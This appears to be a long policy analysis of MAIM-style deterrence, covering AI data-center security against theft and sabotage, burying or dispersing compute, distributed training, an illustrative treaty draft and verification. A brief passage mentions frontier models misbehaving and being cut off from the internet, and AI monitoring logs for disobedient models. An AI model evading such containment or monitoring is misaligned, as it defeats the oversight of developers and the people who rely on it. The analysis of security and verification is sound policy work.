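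The site's computers are divided into strictly separate sections connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. Engineers also use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between sections work as intended.

A foreign intelligence agency would find such a site very hard to penetrate. Fixed software leaves few opportunities to install harmful code, and any code that got in could not report back through a one-way link. The agency might never learn whether its operation had worked or what the model was doing. The 2024 levels dealt only with theft, but the new design also protects the model from secret changes, so it would block some of the covert sabotage on which MAIM depends.

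Although the design is not for training, it could matter in a race for superintelligence. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would involve thousands of copies of a finished AI doing research, and running those copies is inference. But the fixed software would hinder them, since researchers constantly run new experiments, and they would still need another site to train their successors. The first sites of this kind are therefore more likely to protect military AI than a bid for dominance.

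### Measures that stop both thieves and saboteurs

Most of the measures in the higher levels work against anyone who tries to get in, whatever the intruder wants:

| Measure | Effect on a thief | Effect on a rival's spy or saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Removes the outside connection for copying weights | Removes the outside connection for spying or disruption |
| Vetted staff and supervised access | Makes it hard for an employee to take data | Makes it hard for a recruited employee to tamper with equipment |
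| Guarded hardware from trusted suppliers | Reduces the risk of hidden leaks | Reduces the risk of planted faults |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of a very large file | Have little effect on what comes in |
| Encryption of stored weights | Makes a stolen copy useless without the key | Does not prevent deletion or a power failure |

Only the last two measures make theft much harder without also making sabotage much harder. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so if a site could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 116 days to copy a single terabyte. The limit would not block a harmful program, which is sent into the site and can be very small. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A company that serves millions of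 customers has to send out far more data than a closed research site.

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can remember them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, concludes that keeping ideas from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would also make it harder for a rival to recruit insiders who could tell it whether a project was dangerous.

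Strong security may hinder saboteurs even more than thieves. A thief needs to succeed only once, because a company cannot take back a stolen copy, whereas it can often recover from sabotage. Suppose each operation has a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others. In ten attempts, a thief would have a 65 percent chance of getting the weights. A saboteur who needed three successes to stop the project for a year would have only a 7 percent chance. A company that made theft unlikely would therefore make sustained sabotage very unlikely.

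Companies also isolate their models to contain the models' own misbehavior, a reason unrelated to foreign governments. On 23 October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). This makes it harder for a model to reach outside systems, and it gives outsiders one less way to reach the model or influence its training.

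Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees or models. This would help the company catch foreign agents as well as disobedient models.

An agreement could hardly prohibit containment measures. Hendrycks and colleagues justify sabotage partly by the danger that a rival will lose control of its AI, and banning these measures would increase that danger.

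### How much security to allow

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect themselves against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not against superpowers. They argue that full protection would take years and drive away talent, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also think publicly releasing a model that could help make biological weapons may be far worse than having a rival government steal it, because a public release would let terrorists use it too. In their view, trying to keep out superpowers would "heighten MAIM escalation risks".

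Their preferred standard is close to level 3, which leading companies have roughly reached. Even this standard conflicts somewhat with MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues include recruited or blackmailed employees among the possible saboteurs. A company that watches for employees who might leak its weights will also catch some who work for a foreign government.

Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects, and their cyberattacks would be more likely to work. This advice leaves room for level 4 as a possible compromise, since it should stop routine state hacking but not a top-priority operation. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would surely make sabotage a top priority, but it might do the same for stealing the model, so level 4 would not reliably protect the weights from a superpower.

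Any fixed ceiling could also become outdated. In 2024 RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods of theft were feasible for state agencies but probably not for weaker attackers. An agreement could in principle have left only those eight undefended. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that recent AI models may be able to hack as well as some of the most sophisticated attackers. If terrorists can get help from such models, a company may need level 4 or 5 for even the limited protection that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

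The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Delaney works, has also published *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which argues for much stronger protection. It treats both theft and sabotage as threats to Western security. It warns that data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that adding protection later costs more than including it from the start. IAPS wanted NIST, the US standards agency, to develop a security standard for AI data centers. In July 2026, NIST published a draft that analyzes the threats and suggests some solutions.

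Others want to go straight to the highest level, security level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims for American AI companies to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Even if no company made the switch, a rival would know that its chance for cyber sabotage could disappear within months, and might feel pressure to act early.

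The case for full protection is strongest if sabotage would not work. A company with weak security risks theft every day, but leaving it exposed helps only if a rival could stop a dangerous project at the right moment. If Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis are right to doubt that, the company would be risking theft for very little deterrence.

### Secure data in an exposed building

Security specialists distinguish between confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter it) and availability (the system keeps running). An agreement could let companies protect confidentiality and integrity as well as they liked, but restrict what they did to keep a site running under attack.

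It is technically possible to protect a model from theft while leaving its site open to attack. RAND describes its August design as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the model, and one-way links and fixed software don't require a bunker. The site could be above ground, where a missile could destroy it. A rival could also disable it by cutting off its electricity, perhaps through a cyberattack on the power supplier. But large data centers have backup generators, and governments have good reasons to protect power suppliers from everyone, since they may also serve homes and hospitals.

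A shared control might avoid some of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company already has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A rival with access to such a switch could stop a project without seeing the weights. But the rival would have to trust that the owner had not disconnected the switch or moved the work to other chips, and the owner would have to trust the rival not to use the switch for commercial advantage.

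Anthropic's policy recommends that companies prepare for the strongest attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, because members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If the United States and China had such a regime, their companies might not need to defend against each other. But hackers from a third country could exploit any weakness that the companies left for each other's governments.

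Even if a project could be fully protected from theft while staying open to attack, this would create a problem for MAIM, because secure data would hide what an exposed building was doing. A rival might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, unless inspectors could answer its questions without revealing secrets. Preventing theft could also give the rival more reason to attack. Delaney notes that China might not need sabotage if it could keep copying American models. Theft would only partly reduce the pressure to attack, though, because China has fewer chips to run the stolen models.

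### From hacking to physical attack

If strong security defeats cyber sabotage, a rival has to choose between giving up and attacking physically. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to avoid that choice by getting better at disabling AI projects through cyberattacks. They rank cyberattacks below physical attacks on their escalation ladder, and some cyberattacks leave few signs that anyone was responsible. Delaney considers cyberattacks already normal between rivals, but considers bombing another country's civilian AI projects far outside accepted behavior.

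A company's security could change the risk of a physical attack on its AI project. Suppose hacking would stop the project 60 percent of the time if security were weak, but only 10 percent of the time if it were strong. The chance of a physical attack would then depend on how often a government resorted to one after its hackers failed.

| Chance of a physical attack after hacking fails | Overall chance with weak security | Overall chance with strong security |
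|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

In this example, strong security always makes a physical attack 2.25 times as likely, but the absolute increase is large only if the rival is fairly willing to bomb, as a government that expects to lose nearly all its power might be. If fear of nuclear war makes the rival unwilling, strong security adds little danger but removes most of the deterrence that MAIM is meant to provide, because the rival would have no other good way to stop the project.

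Iran's nuclear program is a loose precedent for moving from sabotage to bombing. It was bombed in 2025, about 15 years after the Stuxnet cyberattack, though the collapse of the 2015 deal also contributed. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence within months would have much less time to try other methods after its cyberattacks failed. An existing war would also make it easier to resort to bombing. Delaney thinks attacks on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish if the country were already fighting China over Taiwan.

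## How fast a state could bury or scatter its AI compute

A government that plans to bomb a rival's AI project if hacking fails needs the project's chips to stay within reach of its weapons. An agreement to keep them there is worth little if a state could bury or scatter its chips in a few months. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which no such agreement binds, officials began revising the plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi after Iran's attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country, and some may go underground. Officials are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, and are adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design.

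Nobody outside the project seems to know how much time or money this will add. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, will probably stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. So even a government that Iran had just attacked will probably not bury the chips it wants soonest.

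### A new underground hall

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data center would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for either figure. Burial would take six to ten years if ordinary construction takes two years, as at the Stargate site in Abilene, but 12 to 20 months if it takes 122 days, as the first Colossus reportedly did. The estimate is hard to use without knowing which kind of project it refers to.

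The cost is easier to check. Epoch AI estimates in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that 10 gigawatts of data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, plus about $150 billion for the racks of chips. The table scales these figures to 1 gigawatt, on the assumption that burial multiplies the construction cost by three or five but doesn't change the cost of the chips.

| | 1 gigawatt | 10 gigawatts |
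|---|---|---|
| Above ground | $24 billion | $240 billion |
| Buried, construction cost tripled | $42 billion | $420 billion |
| Buried, construction cost times five | $60 billion | $600 billion |

So a site about ten times as large as any operating today could plausibly cost a total of several hundred billion dollars. Burying a 1-gigawatt site would add perhaps $18 billion to $36 billion, which the United States or China could afford if it thought its survival was at stake.

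There is little engineering evidence because underground data centers have so far been tiny by AI standards. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes them as a specialized and expensive niche that has attracted new interest since the drone strikes in the Gulf. ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026) reports that a $58 million data center opened in June 2026, 100 meters down in a working quarry in the Italian Dolomites. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports that a builder in Kansas priced an underground data center with executive offices at $64 million for a cryptocurrency company. The Abilene site costs about 500 times as much as either.

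Renaissance, a company, claims it can build much larger underground data centers. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a design for up to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment on 30 acres, without grid electricity or city water. The company says the design would reduce long-term costs, and it hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in 2027. If the claim is right, Hendrycks and colleagues are too pessimistic about burial, but the company is selling the design and has no finished site to show. A data center just below the surface might also survive a drone attack but still be vulnerable to a heavy bomb.

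Digging may not be the main expense. Data Center Knowledge's *Hong Kong Mulls Underground Data Centers* (2013) cites a feasibility study that estimated a cavern would cost up to $600,000 per meter. Even if those are US dollars, ten kilometers would cost up to $6 billion, less than a fifth of the price of the Abilene data center. The cost of ordinary caverns is a poor guide to the cost of deep, bomb-resistant ones, but it suggests that a rich state could pay for the excavation.

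Heat is a more serious constraint than space. With the chips that Epoch AI assumes, a gigawatt of computing hardware would fill about 5,100 racks and cover about 2,550 square meters, or half the floor area of Iran's plant at Fordow. Aisles, pumps and electrical equipment would need much more room. The builders would also have to bring about a gigawatt of heat to the surface.

A hall that takes years to build could also be too small by the time it opens. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months for four years, it would grow about 28-fold, and a hall designed to match today's largest site would open with less than 4 percent of the new record. The builder could plan a much bigger hall, but would have to dig and pay for it in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a buried site would be extremely hard to refit if it later needed ten times as many chips.

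### Tunnels and mines that already exist

A state could save most of that time by using an existing underground space. Companies have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. In Data Center Dynamics' *Children of the Cold War*, a seller of converted American missile silos explains that they are cheap because the military already did the hard part. The US government spent about $15 million on each around 1960, or roughly $125 million in 2017 dollars.

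Floor space need not be an obstacle either. One existing underground facility in Kansas covers 150,000 square feet, nearly three times the area of Fordow. Such places usually lack a power plant's worth of electricity and a way to get rid of the heat. Installing both could take years, and much of the work would be visible outside as power lines, a substation and cooling equipment.

Once a tunnel had power and cooling, however, a government would only have to bring in racks and connect them. If that took as long as building the first Colossus, the government might fill the tunnel in about four months, perhaps with chips from its existing data centers. A rival that waited for proof that AI equipment had arrived could lose most of its time to respond, so the most useful warning would come before any chips moved.

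### One training run at several large sites

Dispersal could be faster than burial because the buildings may already exist, but training a model across distant sites may be slow. Developers train a model on large batches of data. After each batch, the chips calculate how every learned number in the model should change, and they must all apply the same changes before continuing. The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange their proposed changes and average them before starting the next batch. The exchange is quick inside one building, but sites in different cities may spend longer exchanging changes than calculating them.

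Epoch AI analyzes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States that are connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites take about five seconds to process each batch. Distance causes little delay, because a signal covers the whole route in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is a much bigger problem, because neighboring sites would need a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable to finish an exchange in a quarter of a second.

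Epoch AI estimates that the whole network for such a connection would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The run would involve about 1.8 million exchanges of a quarter of a second each, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Each exchange would take more than a day over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second.

Companies have already begun to spread training across data centers. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, and Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion to link its sites, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as a model that OpenAI trained at many sites. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers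 apart. Microsoft executive Mark Russinovich, quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, considers training across data centers inevitable at very large scales.

A country that had to build the sites first would need much longer. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, though companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power. The fiber would also need permits in several states. In an emergency, a government might override these rules, but it would still have to build the data centers.

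### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites can also manage with slower connections if they communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces average traffic 500-fold. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. This waste grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

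In a newer version, sites don't have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing networks can provide, and the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same distances. In a separate comparison, models trained this way scored 64.1 percent on standard tests, against 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

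The method also copes well with failures. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year, a system of eight independent groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system designed to work around broken chips. The system can keep running with only one group, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). A group that returns after a long absence copies the latest version of the model from another. But these were accidental failures from which the chips soon recovered, while a bombed data center would be gone for months or years.

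Results with small models may not carry over to frontier ones. Google's 12-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth the size of the largest models whose details are public. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fiber links and found that sending each change with 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of changes a link could carry, with almost no loss of quality. In a test with a very small model, sites could miss 2 percent of the exchanges with little effect. When long outages made them miss about a quarter, the model's error rose by about 16 percent. Repeated attacks on the links might therefore damage a training run even if every data center survived, although nobody has shown this for a large model.

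A state that already has several large, well-connected data centers could scatter a training run across them mainly by changing its software. A rival's satellite images would show the same buildings as before, but losing any one of them would no longer end the run.

### Many small hidden clusters

Smaller clusters would be easier to hide, but much less efficient. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that training a large model on many small clusters is feasible, but that the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. The largest run of this general kind so far, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, whose training run was the largest known in 2025.

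Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 small sites might need six times as much computing as a single site to train an equally good model. A training run that would take four months at one site would then take two years with the same number of chips. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from results with a handful of sites to thousands.

Training over the internet is catching up with the frontier. The compute used in the largest such runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because small companies and volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. A government would have less trouble gathering them, since it could buy chips or take them from companies, but secrecy would still make its project much slower or more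 expensive.

### What survives a strike

Data parallelism leaves a complete copy of the model at every site, and developers also save copies during training. An attacker would have to delete or destroy every copy to make the developer start over. Otherwise the developer loses chips and perhaps a few hours of work, and can continue training wherever it has computing power left.

How much the attack delays the project then depends on how many chips survive. Suppose ten equal sites are halfway through a four-month run when a rival attacks. If training slows in proportion to the chips lost and nobody rebuilds, the remaining work takes as follows:

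| Sites that survive | Time to finish training | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 months | None |
| 5 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 18 months |

Destroying half the sites would take a huge attack and delay the project by only two months. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them to delay it by a year or more, and by then the owner might have built new ones. This supports the view of Abecassis, and of Wildeford and Delaney, that sabotage is more likely to slow an AI project than to end it.

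Once training is complete, even a few surviving sites could be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 AI researchers, each equal to 100 human ones. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the chips running them, the remaining 1,000 AIs would still equal 100,000 human researchers.

Better algorithms make the surviving chips more useful. Rahman uses an estimate that training a model of a given quality takes about a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a run that needs a 1,000-megawatt site today would need about 330 megawatts in a year, 110 in two years and 37 in three. A country that had lost its largest data centers might then repeat the run at sites that had seemed too small to matter. The same trend would help a state trying to escape the agreement, because a tunnel too small for today's frontier training runs could become large enough for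 them without more digging.

Such a run might no longer worry a rival, because frontier models would also have improved, and a project that reached the 2026 standard in 2029 might be far behind. But Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at an absolute level of ability, the point where AI can automate its own development. If that level matters most, a limit on large sites steadily weakens as training takes less compute, though it might remain useful for longer if only the gap between the two countries matters.

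### Whether a rival would have time to react

An agreement leaves enough warning if a rival needs less time to detect a violation and decide what to do than the violator needs to relocate its chips and train the model. Both periods start when the violator begins work on the new site.

Suppose detection takes six months, the decision takes three and training takes four. Four months is close to the longest training run that makes sense at today's pace of progress. A company that trained for much longer would lose to a competitor that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman estimates that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 and spending grows by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors add up to 2.67, and dividing a year by 2.67 gives a maximum run of about four and a half months.

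The result depends mainly on how long the chips take to move:

| Escape route | Detection and decision | Relocation and training | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buried hall, 48 months to build | 9 months | 52 months | 43 months |
| New buried hall, 24 months to build | 9 months | 28 months | 19 months |
| Prepared tunnel, 4 months to fill | 9 months | 8 months | None; one month too late |
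| Existing linked sites, 1 month to switch | 9 months | 5 months | None; four months too late |

All these times are illustrative, but the result for the new hall is fairly robust. Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are wrong and a state could bury a data center as fast as it can build an ordinary one, its rival would have more than a year to spare. The rule would fail only if construction took five months or less. For the rule to hold for the prepared tunnel, the rival would have to cut its detection time from six months to less than five. Detection in three months would leave two months to spare.

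The rule assumes that the rival can still stop the project during training. If the tunnel is too deep to bomb, the rival has to act before the chips are inside, unless it can hack the site or cut off its power. The four months of training then no longer count toward the rival's time to act. This hardly matters for the 48-month hall, since nine months is still far less than 48. But for the prepared tunnel, even a rival that could decide in three months would have to detect the work within one month to act before the tunnel was full.

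A state could also train its model in the open while it prepared the tunnel, then copy the finished weights to chips inside. The training might look like an ordinary commercial project until the transfer. A rival that counted on the extra four months would find the most important work already done.

The decision may take longer than three months. A dispute as long as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar would leave the rival no time to act in any case in the table, including the 48-month hall.

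Slower progress in AI would give governments more time. Rahman expects lower growth rates under strict international limits, and at those rates a worthwhile training run could last about two years. A violator with few chips might need most of that time, although one with plenty could still finish in months. The parties could also slow relocation by agreeing not to connect tunnels and mines to large supplies of power and cooling. That would remove the fastest way to move underground, but it would not affect data centers that companies had already linked to train models together.

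## Which sites a limit would cover and how it could be checked

A ban on wiring up old tunnels would close one loophole, but an agreement would also have to define an AI site, list what its owner may not do to protect it and give the other government a way to check. Nobody appears to have published a text that does this. The nearest model is a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence by restricting AI training and research, drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Although its aim is different, several of its definitions would also suit a limit on protecting AI sites.

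### An illustrative draft

The following draft is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the difficulties concrete:

1. A covered site is one or more buildings, within 10 kilometers of each other and under one owner or operator, that hold AI chips equal to at least 10,000 H100s or can supply at least 10 megawatts to AI chips.
2. Each government declares every covered site on its territory, and every one abroad that it or its companies own or rent. It declares a new site before digging starts.
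3. The chips, cooling equipment and power supply of a covered site stay on land, above ground and under ordinary roofs.
4. Neither government places weapons that can intercept missiles within an agreed distance of a covered site, except those on a list attached to the agreement.
5. No training run uses more than five covered sites.
6. Neither government hides covered sites from the other's satellites. Each admits inspectors a fixed number of times a year and reports every AI chip that it or its companies acquire, move or scrap.

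An outsider could see or count most of what this draft regulates, but the five-site rule is harder to check. The rule is meant to stop a government from spreading a project so widely that no limited attack could end it, but two linked sites look the same from above as two separate ones. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on one job. A test of connection speed alone would have missed Google DeepMind's training run across four American regions, which needed only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

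The five-site rule also doesn't cover finished models. A company with customers around the world runs copies of its model at many data centers, and banning this would disrupt ordinary business. This exemption is a serious gap, because a government could use the same data centers to keep a dangerous model running after an attack.

### Chips, megawatts or use

The right size for the threshold depends on what the agreement is for. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set such a ceiling, and the highest is 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, clusters of different sizes would reach the two ceilings in the following times:

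| Cluster | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 10 months |

A strict limit on training has to cover very small clusters. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A limit on hardening and hiding can have a much higher threshold, because a rival only needs to be able to disable enough compute to stop a large project. A threshold of ten megawatts would be about 1 percent of the capacity of today's largest site, and sites much smaller than that are hard to find from space.

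Counting chips measures computing capacity most directly, but someone has to go inside to do it. Power is easier to check from outside. However, chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a 10-megawatt site could hold four times as much capacity in three years. A threshold based on power alone would also take in cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. A third option is to cover only sites that do a certain kind of work, such as training frontier models. The three thresholds would treat some difficult cases differently:

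| Case | Chip count | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site that could switch from serving users to training | Applies from the start | Applies from the start | Applies only after the switch |
| Military site | Applies, but inspectors may not get in | Applies, but other equipment also uses power | Depends on the owner's word |
| Site in a third country | Applies if the rule follows the chips' user | Applies if the rule follows the chips' user | Depends on the tenant's word |
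| Chip factory | Applies only to finished chips in stock | Applies by mistake | Does not apply |

The strongest argument against a threshold based on use is that the commercial site might already be in a bunker by the time its operator switched to training. The draft covers the site regardless of its use. This burdens the operator less than it might seem, because a data center in an ordinary building can serve customers as well as one underground.

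Military sites would be harder to cover and check. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to let anyone track them. Some of those centers are presumably inside bases that are already hardened, and no army would move its command computers to an exposed site to satisfy a rival. The draft could exempt military sites up to a total of, say, 10,000 H100s for each country. That is less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, too little for a frontier project, but the rival would still want proof that the bases held no more.

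For sites abroad, the draft binds the user of the chips, since the host country may not have signed. For example, an American company could not rent space in the underground part of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi, but the Emirati government could still build that part.

The rule on exposure would not cover chip factories, because they cannot train a model. Inspectors would still need access to the factories' records and stocks to count chips.

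### What counts as hardening

Burying a data center or giving it a blast-resistant roof is plainly hardening, but many other kinds of protection have innocent uses. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller groups hardening with concealment and resilience as forms of deterrence by denial. An agreement could hardly ban resilience, since every backup copy and spare part contributes to it.

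Air defense is the most difficult of these measures. Many American data centers are in Northern Virginia, close to Washington and its air defenses. The list in the draft's fourth clause could exempt these existing defenses, but Golden Dome would protect data centers wherever they were. The United States would have to limit Golden Dome or convince China that it would not work well enough to matter. A government could also keep truck-mounted interceptors far from its data centers in peacetime and drive them there in a crisis.

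Banning backup generators would be unreasonable, because data centers need them for ordinary power cuts. The draft allows generators above ground, where they are as exposed as the rest of the site. Negotiators could also limit on-site fuel to a few days' supply. A fuel limit would do little at a site with its own gas-fired power plant, but the plant would be exposed too.

Storm protection needs a similar allowance, since a data center in Texas or Tennessee has to withstand tornadoes. A workable rule would allow walls and roofs to be as strong as local building codes require for other large industrial buildings. A roof that stops flying debris might also stop fragments from a small drone. The two governments could accept that added protection if they already allowed guards and short-range weapons against terrorists.

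### Checking that a known site is exposed

Most of the tools needed to check a declared site already exist, but small data centers can be hard to recognize from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

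Satellites would be less useful for finding a second hall underneath a declared one. Inspectors could look for one by comparing the electricity entering a site with the heat visibly leaving it, because nearly all the power that chips use becomes heat. If a site took in 300 megawatts and its cooling equipment could remove only 200, the other 100 would have to be going somewhere else. But where Epoch AI could compare its satellite estimates with other figures, some were as much as 23 percent too low, so a hidden hall that used less than about a fifth of a site's power might not stand out.

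Site visits would settle most remaining doubts. Inspectors could measure the roof, walk through the basement, look for shafts and read the electricity meter. They would not need to see a screen or learn which company's model was running, and the operator could cover the racks beforehand. A government serious about the agreement could probably accept such visits within months.

### Checking what the models can do

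A rival can strike an exposed site, but the exposure doesn't show when a strike would be justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, which American officials mistake for a bid for superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real bid. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. To avoid both errors, a government would need to know something about the other side's models.

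Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how to find out. They consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

| Source | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's own activity | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
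| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; needs new equipment and methods |
| Physical sensors | Power use, to compare with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Ready, but depends on how well they lie |
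| National intelligence | Findings from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Familiar, but hard for a third party to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think each source could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect that a determined government could get around the three technical sources. The three that depend on people need little preparation, but their value is uncertain.

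*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at a data center's outside connection that would calculate a short code from all data entering or leaving. The operator could later show inspectors that its declared work matched those codes, which would give them evidence of what had run without handing them all the data at the time.

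None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, since inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test without knowing whether the test measured the right thing. MIRI's David Abecassis points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training ends. Barnett argues that a government might also be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had.

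Barnett suggests that if nobody trusts the monitoring, governments could, as a last resort, switch off or disconnect their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. This is simpler to verify, but the chips can then do no useful work.

### The problem of hidden sites

Inspecting declared sites for exposure or capability accomplishes little if a government has a large undeclared one. It could finish its project there after losing its declared sites, or train a forbidden model there while inspectors watched the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They think data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is deliberately concealing them, but that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s are impossible to rule out if a government is trying to hide them.

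In the table above, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in seven hours, which would defeat a strict limit on training. It would weaken a limit on protection less, because it has only about a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The limit on protection would lose some of this advantage as training came to need less compute.

Such a site would use about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors can generate that much power, so a government might not need to connect the site to the public grid. Sensors that detect underground construction may also be unable to tell whether a tunnel is for a data center or something else.

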